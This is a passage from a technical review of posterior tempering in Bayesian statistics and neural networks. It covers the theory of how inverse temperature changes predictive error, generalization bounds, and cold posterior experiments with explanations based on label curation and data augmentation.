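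At β = 1 the error is still d/(2n). Warming reduces it if tr(IJ⁻¹) is greater than d, and cooling reduces it if the trace is less than d. For example, if a Gaussian model assumes a standard deviation of 1 but the data have a standard deviation of 5, the trace is 25 and the error is (12.5 − 12/β)/n. Warming helps because averaging over a wider posterior spreads out the predictions, which partly makes up for the noise that the model leaves out. The error can become negative, since an average of several parameters can predict better than the best single one. If the data instead have a standard deviation of 0.5, the trace is 0.25, and cooling all the way (β → ∞) cuts the error from 0.5/n to 0.125/n. Both improvements come from the model's wrong standard deviation, not from a change in the amount of data.

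In singular models ν can depend on β, and temperature can have a very large effect even when the model matches the source. Two small networks illustrate this. One is the earlier network y = abx, with a and b between 0 and 1. The other has ten inputs and a single linear hidden unit, with Gaussian priors centered on zero for all eleven weights. In both cases the inputs and the noise have unit variance, the true output is zero and λ is 1/2. The table gives n times the predictive error in the limit of large n:

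| β | Regular model, one parameter | y = abx | Ten inputs, one hidden unit | Real dataset of nβ examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 3.3 | 0.06 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.26 | 4.1 | 0.05 |
| → ∞ | 0.5 | 0.25 | 5 | 0 |

All three models have the same λ, so the theory of free energy gives them the same learning curve on real data, but they respond very differently to temperature. In y = abx, the product ab can't be negative, so a wide posterior predicts too large an output on average, and cooling brings the average down. In the ten-input network, positive and negative weights cancel in a warm posterior, so the average prediction is close to the correct value of zero. As β goes to infinity, this network turns into ordinary least squares with ten free coefficients, and its error rises to 10/(2n).

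Watanabe describes maximum likelihood, the limit of infinite β, as less accurate than Bayesian prediction in singular models. This holds for the ten-input network but not for y = abx. As Ng and colleagues point out, nobody knows how ν depends on β for realistic networks, so the formula can't be used to predict which temperature is best for them.

### How warm a posterior can be before its predictions change

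For the Gaussian mean, expanding the exact predictive error in powers of 1/n gives

$$\frac{1}{2n}-\frac{1}{4n^2}+\frac{1}{4n^2}\Big(\frac1\beta-1\Big)^2.$$

Prediction error is lowest at β = 1, but the minimum is extremely shallow. With 1,000 examples, cooling to zero temperature adds 0.00000025 to an error of 0.0005. Warming matters only once 1/(4n²β²) is comparable to 1/(2n), which happens when β is about 1/√(2n), or 0.022 for 1,000 examples. Above that threshold, the effective sample size is a very poor guide to prediction quality. For example, 10,000 examples at β = 0.02 have an effective sample size of 200 but give predictions about as good as those from 8,900 real examples.

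McLatchie and colleagues found such a threshold when they simulated this model with datasets of 2, 10, 100 and 1,000 observations. They report that it appears to scale as n^(−1/2). The error curves are nearly flat in β above the threshold.

*Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (Ray, Avella Medina and Rush, 2026) finds the same scale by studying the posterior mean. It proves that in regular models, the tempered posterior approaches a Gaussian centered on the maximum-likelihood estimate, with covariance proportional to 1/(nβ), as long as nβ grows without limit. But the prior shifts the posterior mean away from that estimate by an amount of order 1/(nβ). Once β falls to about 1/√n, this shift is as large as the estimate's sampling error.

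The threshold is higher in models with more parameters. In linear regression with d inputs, the posterior's width adds about d/(nβ) to the predictive variance, so the predictions change noticeably once β falls to about √(d/(2n)). With 100 inputs and 10,000 examples, this threshold is 0.07. If there are as many inputs as examples, no range of warm temperatures leaves the predictions unchanged.

McLatchie and colleagues also prove a general theorem for β anywhere in a fixed interval that excludes zero and infinity. It bounds how far the tempered prediction can be from the prediction of the best-fitting parameter in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. With high probability, this distance is at most about twice the larger of two quantities: the radius around the optimal parameter that contains nearly all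 of the posterior, and a measure of how far the best-fitting parameter is from the optimum. Both quantities shrink as n grows, and the bound holds for all temperatures in the interval at once. A second theorem gives a similar result for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Neither theorem requires the model to be correct, and a simulated regression with a misspecified model behaved in the same way as the Gaussian.

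The theorem shows that the predictions at different temperatures converge, but the excess error also shrinks, so temperature can still change it by a large factor. With a true standard deviation of 0.5 in the example above, cooling cuts the excess error by three quarters at every large n, although the reduction of 0.375/n soon becomes negligible in the total loss. Temperature also still affected the predictions for some datasets of 100 observations when McLatchie and colleagues simulated yes-or-no data. They note that Bayesian neural networks never satisfy the theorem's assumptions, which require the posterior to concentrate around one optimal parameter.

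The flat curves make β hard to tune. When McLatchie and colleagues chose it by leave-one-out cross-validation, the best β in small samples of the Gaussian model was usually zero or infinity. Ray and colleagues did the same for linear regression, with 1,000 simulated datasets per sample size. When the model was correct, about half of the chosen values were effectively infinite in large samples, and the rest shrank roughly as n^(−0.63).

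Leaving out a relevant input made the chosen β shrink roughly as 1/n, so the effective sample size stayed about constant as the dataset grew. The likely reason, as in the misspecified Gaussian example, is that the missing input adds a fixed amount of variance that the model doesn't account for, and only a posterior whose width doesn't shrink can supply it.

### Generalization bounds for Langevin training

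The results so far are for large n with the model held fixed. *PAC-Bayesian* theorems bound the gap between test error and training error for models of any size. The bound depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence of a distribution over parameters from the prior, divided by n.

Harel, Wolanowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics*, apply this to Langevin training that starts from a draw from the prior. Their β multiplies the average loss, so it equals nβ here. Their argument is short. Let q be the distribution of the weights at some moment during training and p the tempered posterior. Writing ⟨L_n⟩ for an average training loss and Z for the posterior's normalizing constant,

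$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\varphi)=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)-n\beta\langle L_n\rangle_q-\log Z.$$

Langevin training never increases the divergence from its own stationary distribution, a version of the second law of thermodynamics. The term KL(q‖p) is therefore at most its initial value KL(φ‖p), which is nβ⟨L_n⟩_φ + log Z. The normalizing constants cancel, and the divergence from the prior is at most nβC, where C is the average training loss under the prior. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of dataset, the expected gap is then at most

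$$\sqrt{\frac{\beta C}{2}+\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

This holds at every moment of training and for any number of parameters, if the dynamics are continuous in time and the regularizer matches the initial distribution.

In this notation the first term contains β but not n, so the bound depends on the ratio of effective to real sample size, not on effective sample size alone. A binary classifier that starts out guessing has a cross-entropy loss of about 0.69. Ignoring the small confidence term, the bound on its gap is 0.06 at β = 0.01, 0.19 at β = 0.1 and 0.59 at β = 1. At β = 0.1, the guarantee is nearly the same for a thousand examples as for a million. At β = 1 the guarantee is useless because the bound exceeds 0.5, the error from guessing.

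Test error can be large even when the gap is small, because noise can raise the training error. Harel and colleagues note this and find that, in linear regression, the noise is harmless only when the effective sample size is much larger than the number of parameters and much smaller than the number of real examples. Watanabe's formulas give the same lower limit, since the single-draw error of a regular model is small only when nβ is much larger than d.

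Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2026), in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*, explain why bounds that are the same for real and random labels can't be useful for cold posteriors. At a low temperature, a large network can memorize random labels, which gives it a small training error but a test error of one half. Such a bound must therefore allow a gap of nearly one half between training and test error for every dataset.

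Their solution is to make the bound depend on how the training loss falls as β rises. In this report's notation (their β is also nβ), the tempered posterior's divergence from the prior is exactly

$$n\int_0^\beta\big(\langle L_n\rangle_b-\langle L_n\rangle_\beta\big)\,db,$$

where ⟨L_n⟩_b is the average training loss at inverse temperature b. If the loss always lies between 0 and 1 and a draw from the posterior has zero training loss, then with high probability its test loss is at most

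$$\frac{2}{n}\Big(A+\log\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}\Big),\qquad A=n\int_0^\beta\langle L_n\rangle_b\,db.$$

The area A is the free energy of the tempered posterior. At β = 1, it also equals the total loss from predicting the examples one after another, so a network that learns quickly from its first few real examples gets a low bound.

This bound depends very differently on n and β. Suppose some parameters fit the data perfectly and A is about λ log(nβ), with λ = 50. At δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.09 for 10,000 examples at β = 1 and about 0.93 for 1,000 examples at β = 10, although the effective sample size and the area are the same in both cases. Cooling makes the guarantee slightly worse because it raises A slowly and leaves the divisor n unchanged, whereas collecting real data makes the guarantee much better.

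Maurer and colleagues tested the idea with SGLD on 8,000 images at values of β from 0 to 8. One task was to separate the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. With the true labels, the training error fell from 0.5 to 0.17 at β = 1/16 and to 0.1 at β = 1/8. With random labels it fell much more slowly, reaching about 0.1 at β = 8. The areas under the two curves of training error against β therefore differ greatly, even though both end low. The resulting bounds were close to the test error for the true labels and above 0.5 for the random ones.

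These numbers are not rigorous guarantees, because SGLD samples the posterior too inaccurately for the theorem to apply. Maurer and colleagues therefore rescaled the areas until the bound for random labels was one half, and assumed the same factor was right for the true labels. On the full ten-digit task, the calibrated bounds were much looser, at 0.25 for a fully connected network with a test error of 0.034 and 0.20 for a convolutional network with a test error of 0.018.

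### Reading a learning curve from a temperature sweep

A learning curve shows how error falls with the number of real examples. Tempering preserves its general shape, because in Watanabe's formulas both errors still fall as 1/n at any fixed β. Recovering the curve from a single dataset by varying β is harder.

A warm posterior on n examples can stand in for a smaller dataset of m = nβ examples if one compares the warm posterior's single-draw error with the smaller dataset's predictive error. When β is small, λ/(nβ) dominates the single-draw error, and the predictive error of m real examples at β = 1 is λ/m. The single-draw errors of a warm posterior therefore follow the ordinary predictive learning curve. In the Gaussian example, the single-draw error of 1,000 examples at β = 0.01 is 0.0505, and the predictive error of ten real examples is 0.0477. The match doesn't depend on ν, so it holds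 in singular models too. For the two small networks above, n times the single-draw error at β = 0.1 is 5.2 and 5.5, compared with 5 for the real dataset.

The match comes from the free energy, whose excess over the loss of w₀ grows at a rate of about λ/m with either real data or tempering. That rate is the predictive error with real data and the average excess training loss with tempering. In a warm posterior, the excess training loss nearly equals the single-draw error.

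A temperature sweep gives the wrong curve if its errors are compared with errors of the same kind from real datasets. The sweep's predictive error is flat in a regular model. Its single-draw error is only λ/(λ + ν(1)) times the single-draw error from real datasets, or half of it in a regular model.

The match also requires an effective sample size large enough for the formulas to hold. In the previous section's linear model with 1,000 input features, 10,000 examples at β = 0.01 give an average single-draw error of about 0.87, while 100 real examples give a predictive error of about 0.33. When there are fewer effective examples than features, most of a single draw is still random variation from the prior, which averaging over draws would remove.

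Changing the temperature cannot extend the learning curve beyond the data already collected. As the inverse temperature β grows, the single-draw error and the predictive error both approach the error of the best-fitting parameter, which is d/(2n) in a regular model. For ten observations from the Gaussian, that limit is 0.05, ten times the predictive error with a hundred real observations.

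## Experiments that vary the temperature

Nobody knows how a neural network's singular fluctuation depends on β, so large-sample theory can't determine which temperature gives the best predictions. Researchers have therefore tested this by sampling weights at several temperatures, with the dataset fixed, and comparing the predictions on test data. If lowering the temperature worked like adding data, predictions should keep improving as the temperature falls.

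### The cold posterior effect

In 2020 Wenzel and colleagues varied the temperature for two networks. The first was ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network trained on the 50,000 small photographs of CIFAR-10. The second was a CNN-LSTM, which has both convolutional and recurrent layers, trained on 20,000 IMDB film reviews to classify reviews as positive or negative. Both networks had a standard Gaussian prior on every weight. Wenzel and colleagues tempered the prior as well as the likelihood (full tempering), and T = 1 gave the ordinary Bayes posterior.

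The ordinary posterior predicted worse than a single network trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which reached 92.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10. ResNet-20's accuracy and its average log-probability on test labels both improved markedly once the temperature T was below 1/10, and even at T = 10⁻⁴ the ensemble of sampled networks beat the SGD network. The CNN-LSTM did best at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2.

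Wenzel and colleagues count a dataset at temperature T as 1/T copies of itself. By this count, the 20,000 reviews count as between 100,000 and 2 million at the review classifier's best temperatures. At T = 10⁻⁴, 50,000 photographs count as 500 million.

A faulty sampler could produce such a result, so they devoted much of their work to checking the sampler. They used Langevin sampling with momentum and friction. The step size shrank to zero over each cycle of 50 epochs (passes through the training set), and they saved one network at the end of the cycle, when the simulation was most accurate. A CIFAR-10 run took 1,500 epochs and produced 27 networks.

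The momenta can also be used to check the sampler's temperature. In a correct simulation, the average squared momentum of a weight, divided by its fictitious mass, equals T. The average product of a weight and its energy gradient gives a second estimate of T. Both networks passed these checks, but a sampler can run at the right temperature without reaching every important region of the posterior.

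They also compared their sampler with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slower method that uses the whole dataset for every gradient and corrects its errors by rejecting some proposed moves. They ran both on small networks with synthetic data drawn from the prior, for which T = 1 must be best on average. The two methods agreed, and T = 1 was best. On the real tasks, cold posteriors did better than T = 1 at every batch size they tried, and on CIFAR-10 at every prior variance they tried. In fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10, the best temperature fell as they added layers or units.

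### Papers that had already cooled

Wenzel and colleagues then found cold posteriors throughout the earlier literature, some of them accidental. Li and colleagues (2016) sampled at T = 1/√n because of a mistake in their implementation. For a dataset of 50,000 examples, that temperature gives an effective sample size of about 11 million. Zhang and colleagues (2020) accidentally used T = 1/√50,000, and added a study of tempering when they revised their paper. Leimkuhler and colleagues (2019) used temperatures below 0.001.

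Other researchers had lowered the temperature deliberately. Heek and Kalchbrenner (2020) counted their data five times to account roughly for *data augmentation*, which means training on randomly altered copies of each image. In variational methods, researchers usually shrank the penalty for moving away from the prior, which tempers only the likelihood. Osawa and colleagues (2019) divided this penalty by 5 or 10, also to account for augmentation, and Ashukha and colleagues (2020) multiplied it by factors between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published work in Bayesian deep learning that performed well at T = 1.

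### Exact sampling and augmentation

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues applied HMC to networks of practical size, using 512 specialized chips. Their CIFAR-10 run took as much computation as 60 million epochs of ordinary training and yielded 720 sampled networks. They did not use data augmentation, because random alterations have no clear meaning in a likelihood. They also replaced batch normalization, because it makes the output for one example depend on the others in its batch.

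At T = 1, these ensembles beat SGD and even ensembles of 50 separately trained networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the IMDB reviews. So the ordinary posterior is not inherently poor for such networks.

Izmailov and colleagues varied the temperature on only one of these three tasks, the IMDB reviews, where they ran HMC with T between 0.03 and 10. T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log-probability, while colder posteriors were slightly better calibrated (their confidence matched their accuracy more closely). This contradicts the earlier IMDB result from Wenzel and colleagues, possibly because of how they ran their sampler. When Izmailov and colleagues ran that sampler's published code with its default settings, they got 85.5% accuracy at T = 1, compared with the 81% originally reported.

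On CIFAR-10 they could reproduce the cold posterior effect with the same code, so they switched augmentation and batch normalization on and off:

| Augmentation | Batch normalization | Accuracy at T = 1 | Accuracy at T = 0.1 | Log loss at T = 1 | Log loss at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Yes | No | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| No | Yes | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.40 | 0.48 |
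| No | No | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.47 | 0.57 |

Cooling helped by about four percentage points with augmentation and hurt by two to three without it. Batch normalization made little difference. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that the benefit of cooling is largely an artifact of augmentation. They suggest that cooling may be reasonable with augmentation because the altered copies amount to more data. Wenzel and colleagues had also tried removing both augmentation and batch normalization. They called the result slightly inconclusive but judged that cooling still helped, whereas Izmailov and colleagues read the same plot as showing nearly optimal performance at T = 1.

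The table is strong evidence that augmentation matters, but it compares only two temperatures and uses samples from the minibatch sampler instead of HMC. Without augmentation, the best temperature could still be slightly below 1.

The best temperature also depends on the test images. For a small network trained on handwritten digits, HMC at T = 1, HMC at T = 0.001 and SGD were about equally accurate on clean test images. When Izmailov and colleagues added noise to the images, accuracy at T = 1 fell much faster than SGD's. At one noise level, an SGD network got nearly 60% right, while a single draw from the T = 1 posterior got about 20%. Cooling to T = 0.001 closed the gap. Their explanation is that individual draws at T = 1 are worse than SGD networks, and that averaging makes up for this on clean images but not on noisy ones.

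### Choosing the temperature from the data

Ng and colleagues looked for a way to find a good temperature with less computation than sampling at many temperatures. They raise the network's predicted probabilities to the power β and rescale them to add up to one, then choose the weights and β together to maximize the likelihood of the training data, stopping when the fit to a validation set no longer improves. This takes a single SGD run, after which they sample once, at the β they found.

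They compared this method with a grid of nine values of β from 0.1 to 1,000, using the sampler of Wenzel and colleagues. The regression tasks were to predict the strength of concrete, the energy use of buildings and the condition of a ship's engine. In the table, a higher log-probability is better:

| Task | Training examples | Chosen β, five runs | Test log-probability, β = 1 | Chosen β | Best β on grid |
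|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 824 | 0.08–0.17 | −0.51 | −0.19 | −0.22 |
| Energy | 614 | 4–8 | 1.22 | 1.29 | 1.31 |
| Naval | 9,547 | roughly 30–50 | 1.376 | 1.382 | 1.382 |
| MNIST digits | 60,000 | 2–4 | −0.021 | −0.018 | −0.018 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 3–21 | −0.333 | −0.317 | −0.319 |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | 50,000 | 7–14 | −0.343 | −0.232 | −0.229 |

The method did about as well as the grid, and on the image tasks it was eight times faster. A common shortcut is to train the network first and fit β afterwards. On augmented CIFAR-10, the shortcut gave a β of only about 1.6 and an accuracy of 90.5%, compared with 92.8% when Ng and colleagues fitted the network and β together.

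The concrete data favored a warm posterior, with β = 0.1. For both the concrete and energy data, the simplest reading is that β mostly corrects a wrong guess about the noise. Taken literally, β = 0.1 would instead mean that the 824 concrete measurements should count as about 80. The reported scores imply that the regression model assumed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, or a variance of 0.01 (an appendix gives 0.1 as the variance, which doesn't fit the scores). Dividing the variance of 0.01 by the chosen β gives about 0.08 for concrete and 0.002 for energy, close to the networks' actual squared errors on test data. If the model had assumed a different noise level, the best β for the same data would have been different.

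The naval scores support this interpretation. With an assumed variance of 0.01, no prediction can score above 1.384, and the network already reached 1.376 at β = 1. When Ng and colleagues also used the tempered noise level for the predictions, the score rose from 1.38 to 3.16, and it reached 3.71 at the best β on the grid.

On CIFAR-10 without augmentation, they found a mild cold posterior effect, with accuracy rising from 89.1% to 89.9%. This conflicts with the results of Izmailov and colleagues, and the choice of temperatures doesn't seem to be the reason. Two of the five runs had β of about 20, and scores varied so little between runs that neither of those two could have done worse than β = 1. But Izmailov and colleagues saw clearly worse results at β = 10. Both groups used versions of the same minibatch sampler, so differences in settings may be responsible.

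Stronger augmentation gradually raised the best β. All three groups found a large effect with augmentation, but without it the effect is small at most and its direction is uncertain.

Results at the coldest settings need more caution because the sampled posteriors were warmer than their nominal temperatures. At a nominal β of 1,000, the β estimated from the sampler's momenta was about 850 for CIFAR-10 without augmentation and between 200 and 430 for the naval data.

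### Intermediate temperatures in 2026

In *Controlled Langevin Dynamics for Sampling of Feedforward Neural Networks Trained with Minibatches*, Zambon, Caruso and colleagues (2026) measured the noise that minibatches add to the gradients and injected correspondingly less noise of their own. On a network with about 11,000 weights, the average loss, weight norm and training error agreed with those from HMC to within about 2%. They then sampled a network with a million weights, too large for HMC to explore.

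In the synthetic task, each of ten classes had a reference pattern of 100 plus and minus signs, and each example was a copy of one pattern with 35.5% of its signs flipped. About a tenth of the examples were closer to another class's pattern than to their own, so no classifier could be expected to get much below 10% error on new examples.

As the temperature rose, the average training loss jumped at T ≈ 2·10⁻⁷, and the test error dropped. The test error stayed at its lowest, about 11.3%, from just above the jump to about T = 10⁻⁶. At T = 10⁻⁷, below the jump, the network misclassified only 1.4% of its training examples but 17% of new ones. It had memorized examples that looked like they belonged to the wrong class. Training with the Adam optimizer reached a test error of 11.2%, but only when Zambon and colleagues stopped it early using a validation set. By contrast, sampling at an intermediate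 temperature stayed near its best error indefinitely.

These temperatures look extremely cold because Zambon and colleagues divide the *average* loss by T, while Wenzel and colleagues divide the total. With the average loss, the ordinary posterior is at T = 1/n, and in the notation used here β = 1/(nT). The large network had five training examples per weight, or about 5.03 million examples, which puts the ordinary posterior at T = 2·10⁻⁷. The jump is therefore at β ≈ 1, and the overfitted networks at T = 10⁻⁷ have β ≈ 2. The best range runs from β ≈ 1 down to 0.2, which means an ordinary or warm posterior.

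The same architecture gave a different result on FashionMNIST, a set of 60,000 images of clothing, each reduced to 100 signs. Test error stayed at about 20% for all T between 5·10⁻⁸ and 5·10⁻⁷. With so few examples, these temperatures correspond to β between about 330 and 33, which is very cold. Yet the effective sample size nβ, which is 1/T on this scale, was between 2 and 20 million, overlapping the 1 to 5 million of the synthetic task. The actual dataset sizes differed by a factor of more than 80. The good range of nβ did not follow the number of examples here, though two tasks can't establish a rule.

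In *Sampling weights at intermediate temperatures is optimal* (September 2026), Ghiringhelli, Zambon and Tiana applied the same sampler to transformers that learned to fill in hidden amino acids in protein sequences. One set of experiments used 1,000 synthetic training sequences, generated to fold into the same known structure. They compared transformers with one or four blocks to a feedforward network about the size of the four-block transformer.

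Temperatures here are relative to the peak of the specific heat, the temperature at which the average loss rises fastest. Test error was lowest at 1.3 times this temperature for the one-block transformer and at 1.1 times for the other two networks. At these best temperatures, it was 0.01 to 0.04 lower than with early-stopped Adam. The feedforward network's loss jumped sharply at the peak, while the transformers' loss rose smoothly, so a wider range of temperatures worked well for them. A ratio to the peak doesn't show whether the best temperature is warmer or colder than that of the Bayesian posterior.

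On ten families of natural proteins, the best temperature was just above the peak for seven and well below it for three. Sampling at the best temperature gave a lower test error than early-stopped Adam in three families, about the same error in five and a higher error in two.

The best temperature also depended on what the network was used for. A transformer's attention matrix, which records how much each position draws on every other, tends to resemble the map of which amino acids touch in the folded protein. In the one-block transformer, the resemblance was closest at temperatures well above the one that gave the best sequence predictions.

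*Replica Theory of Spherical Boltzmann Machine Ensembles* (Tulinski, Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies the spherical Boltzmann machine, a model that can be solved exactly. A Boltzmann machine assigns probabilities to data through adjustable couplings between variables, and in the spherical version the variables are real numbers whose squares have a fixed sum. Tulinski and colleagues tempered the prior and likelihood together, so T = 1 is the ordinary posterior. They also sampled ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and found a best temperature between 0 and 1, but they scored the network only on the 1,000 test images farthest from the training data, so this result does not measure ordinary test performance.

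With the definitions of temperature converted, the main results are:

| Experiment | Ordinary posterior at | Best temperature | Best β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wenzel and colleagues, CIFAR-10, augmented | T = 1 | below 0.1 | above 10 |
| Wenzel and colleagues, IMDB | T = 1 | 0.01–0.2 | 5–100 |
| Izmailov and colleagues, IMDB | T = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Zambon and colleagues, synthetic patterns | T = 2·10⁻⁷ | 2·10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 0.2–1 |
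| Zambon and colleagues, FashionMNIST | T = 1.7·10⁻⁵ | 5·10⁻⁸ to 5·10⁻⁷ | 33–330 |
| Tulinski and colleagues, CIFAR-10 outliers | T = 1 | between 0 and 1 | above 1 |

Another difference is that Zambon and colleagues report the average error of single draws, while the other rows give scores for predictions averaged over many networks.

### What an intermediate optimum means

Collecting more examples usually improves predictions, and with a correct model and prior it never makes them worse on average. Cooling the posterior, however, can make them much worse. In the synthetic task of Zambon and colleagues, raising β from 1 to 2 doubles the effective sample size to about ten million but increases the test error from 11% to 17%.

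Lowering the temperature reduces the loss from variation among the sampled weights but increases the loss from fitting chance features of the sample. The best temperature is where the second effect begins to outweigh the first. Adding real data involves no such trade-off, because it reduces both kinds of loss. In Watanabe's formula for single draws, an intermediate β can be best only if the singular fluctuation rises with β, which it doesn't do in a regular model.

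Tulinski and colleagues' theory let them vary the temperature T and the number of training examples together. They placed between 200 and 1,000 training points along a line and scored the model on a test point away from it. The best T grew in proportion to the number of training points and was roughly equal to it, so the best effective sample size was about one in every case. The test point came from a different source than the training data, and a wide posterior allows for that difference. Ray and colleagues saw the same scaling in regression when they left out a relevant input.

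For networks, Wenzel and colleagues came closest to such a comparison. They trained on datasets of different sizes, but only at T = 1, and compared the result with weights that SGD had optimized for the same posterior, which is roughly the T = 0 limit. On CIFAR-10, the T = 1 ensemble had a much better log-probability when data were scarce, and the optimized weights were better when data were plentiful. On the reviews, the T = 1 ensemble got worse faster than the optimized weights as the dataset shrank. Whether cooling helps depends on the number of real examples, and in opposite ways on the two tasks. No fixed conversion between temperature and dataset size could therefore fit both.

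## Explanations that treat cooling as a corrected data count

Several proposed causes of the cold posterior effect would justify counting each example more than once. For example, if five people had to agree on a label before it entered the dataset, that label represents five votes, but the ordinary posterior counts it as one. In other explanations, β corrects something else, such as the assumed label noise, the prior or a poor approximation to the posterior. The model and the training data determine the amount of evidence, so if the best β measures this amount, it shouldn't change when only the test images, the scoring rule or the approximation changes.

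### Labels that several people agreed on

People who build image datasets usually leave out ambiguous images. Aitchison models this curation as a vote. S people label each image independently, each choosing label y with probability p(y|x,w), and the image enters the dataset only if they all agree. The probability that all of them choose y is

$$p(y\mid x,w)^S,$$

which is the tempered likelihood with β = S. Each discarded image contributes a factor too, the probability that the labelers disagree, $1-\sum_y p(y\mid x,w)^S$. With those factors included, the posterior is an ordinary Bayesian one and β is simply the number of labelers. But the discarded images are usually gone, so in practice a tempered posterior leaves their factors out.

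Leaving out the discarded images changes the posterior's estimate. Suppose labelers call a certain kind of image a cat 70% of the time and a dog 30% of the time, and an image is kept only if three labelers agree. They agree on "cat" 34.3% of the time and on "dog" 2.7%, so 93% of the kept images are labeled "cat". Raising the likelihood to the third power makes the posterior more certain of 93%, whereas including the discarded images would bring the estimate back to 70%.

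For predicting the labels of a curated test set, 93% is the right answer. Multiplying the logits (the network's outputs before the softmax) behind the labelers' probabilities by S gives the distribution of curated labels. A prior that suits the individual labelers therefore favors logits that are S times too small for curated data. Cooling helps by weakening the prior's pull toward small values, so here β partly corrects the scale of the prior.

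Aitchison's toy experiments fit this reading. They used a Gaussian process with 50 inputs on a line, averaged over 20 runs:

| Training | Testing | Best β |
|---|---|---|
| No curation | No curation | 1 |
| Curated, exact likelihood with the discarded inputs | The same | 1 |
| Curated, single-labeler likelihood, discarded inputs left out | Discarded inputs included | about 1 |
| Curated, single-labeler likelihood, discarded inputs left out | Discarded inputs left out | roughly S |

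The last two rows differ only in how Aitchison tested the model, but the best β changes from about 1 to about S. A small neural network with 100 training examples showed the same trend as the last row, with a best β somewhat above S, although the curves were so flat at large S that the optimum was hard to locate.

Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, found the same dependence on the test set in experiments with photographs. They simulated labelers with copies of a trained network, each drawing a label at random from the network's predicted probabilities. The cold posterior effect appeared when they curated both the training and test sets, but not when they curated only the training set.

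### Counting real votes

Galaxy Zoo 2, in which about 50 volunteers classified each galaxy, is one of two datasets that record the individual votes. Aitchison compared 12,500 galaxies chosen at random with the 12,500 on which the volunteers agreed most, using 2,500 of each for training. As the temperature fell, test error and test loss changed by a factor of about three for the high-agreement galaxies, but by only about 20% for the random ones.

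The other dataset, CIFAR-10H, has about 50 labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The labelers all agreed on almost half the images. Aitchison trained on these 10,000 images and tested on the usual 50,000 training images. With one label per image, cooling helped a great deal. With all the labels at β = 1, the cold posterior effect almost disappeared, as expected if a single label had been equivalent to many.

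Noci and colleagues repeated this experiment with two changes. They first replaced the 50 human labels with one slightly smoothed label, weighted 50 times. This also removed the effect, so the strength of the likelihood mattered whether or not the extra votes were real. They then drew smaller numbers of labels per image from the recorded votes. A cold posterior helped only with five or fewer labels, and β = 1 or lower was best with ten or more. If 50 votes were the right count, ten labels should still have needed a β of about 5.

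Noci and colleagues checked the code and found that Aitchison's runs, like their own, used data augmentation. Augmentation alone is enough to produce a large cold posterior effect on CIFAR-10, so the heavier likelihood may have been compensating for augmentation rather than curation.

### How many examples is an augmented image worth?

Osawa and colleagues divided the penalty for leaving the prior by 5 or 10 because, they said, augmentation "increases the effective sample size". Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021) quote this remark in *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect* and argue that it is wrong. A photograph can be rotated by infinitely many angles, so counting each altered copy as an example would give the data infinite weight and make the prior irrelevant. A more fundamental problem is that all the copies reuse the label one person gave the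 original photograph. They would be independent evidence only if different people had labeled them.

Standard augmentation replaces each image with a random alteration at every step, which in effect averages the log-probability over alterations. The result isn't a proper likelihood, because the class probabilities can add up to less than 1. Suppose a network choosing between "cat" and "dog" gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on one version of an image and 0.5 on another. Averaging the logarithms and exponentiating gives 0.67 for "cat" and 0.22 for "dog", which add up to 0.89. Nabarro and colleagues instead averaged the probabilities or the logits, and used the average as the prediction for the original image. Each image then has one label and one valid likelihood, however many alterations there are.

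They tested this with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, saving 300 sampled networks per run. They either fixed eight augmentations in advance, which let them compute the likelihood exactly, or drew fresh ones, which gives a close lower bound. In each case they averaged either the logits or the probabilities over the augmentations. Cooling still helped in three of the four combinations. The exception was averaging logits over fixed augmentations, which gave the worst predictions. Averaging probabilities over fresh augmentations at T = 0.001 gave the best. An invalid likelihood therefore can't be the whole reason cooling helps with augmented data.

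Bachmann, Noci and Hofmann (2022), in *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks*, do treat temperature as a count, but of correlated examples. Their simplest case can be solved exactly. The n original examples come from a Gaussian with unknown mean and variance σ². Each is replaced by B copies with independent noise of variance σ_η² added. If one wrongly treats all Bn copies as independent, the tempered posterior matches the correct one at

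$$T^*=\frac{\sigma_\eta^2+B\sigma^2}{\sigma_\eta^2+\sigma^2}.$$

T* is between 1 and B, so the effective number of examples, Bn/T*, is between n and Bn. Bachmann and colleagues call this posterior hot because they start from Bn examples, and T* is above 1 on that scale. Most other researchers start from n examples, so they would call the same posterior cold, because their β is B/T*, which is above 1.

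This count is in altered examples, which are noisier than originals. With σ_η² = σ² and ten copies of each original, every original counts as 1.8 altered examples. But an altered example has twice the variance of an original and is worth only half as much, so the ten copies together are worth 0.91 of the original they came from. Adding noise to a number can't reveal more about its mean. With photographs, augmentation does add the information that small shifts and flips don't change the label, but this is knowledge about the function to be learned, not extra observations.

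Pitas and Arbel (2023), in *The Fine Print on Tempered Posteriors*, summarize Bachmann and colleagues as arguing that augmentation reduces the effective number of samples. That is true relative to Bn, but in Bachmann and colleagues' theory the number rises or stays the same relative to n. They disagree with Nabarro and colleagues over whether it can exceed n. Both groups agree that copies of one image aren't independent, and that the effective number is n when the model gives the same output for every copy.

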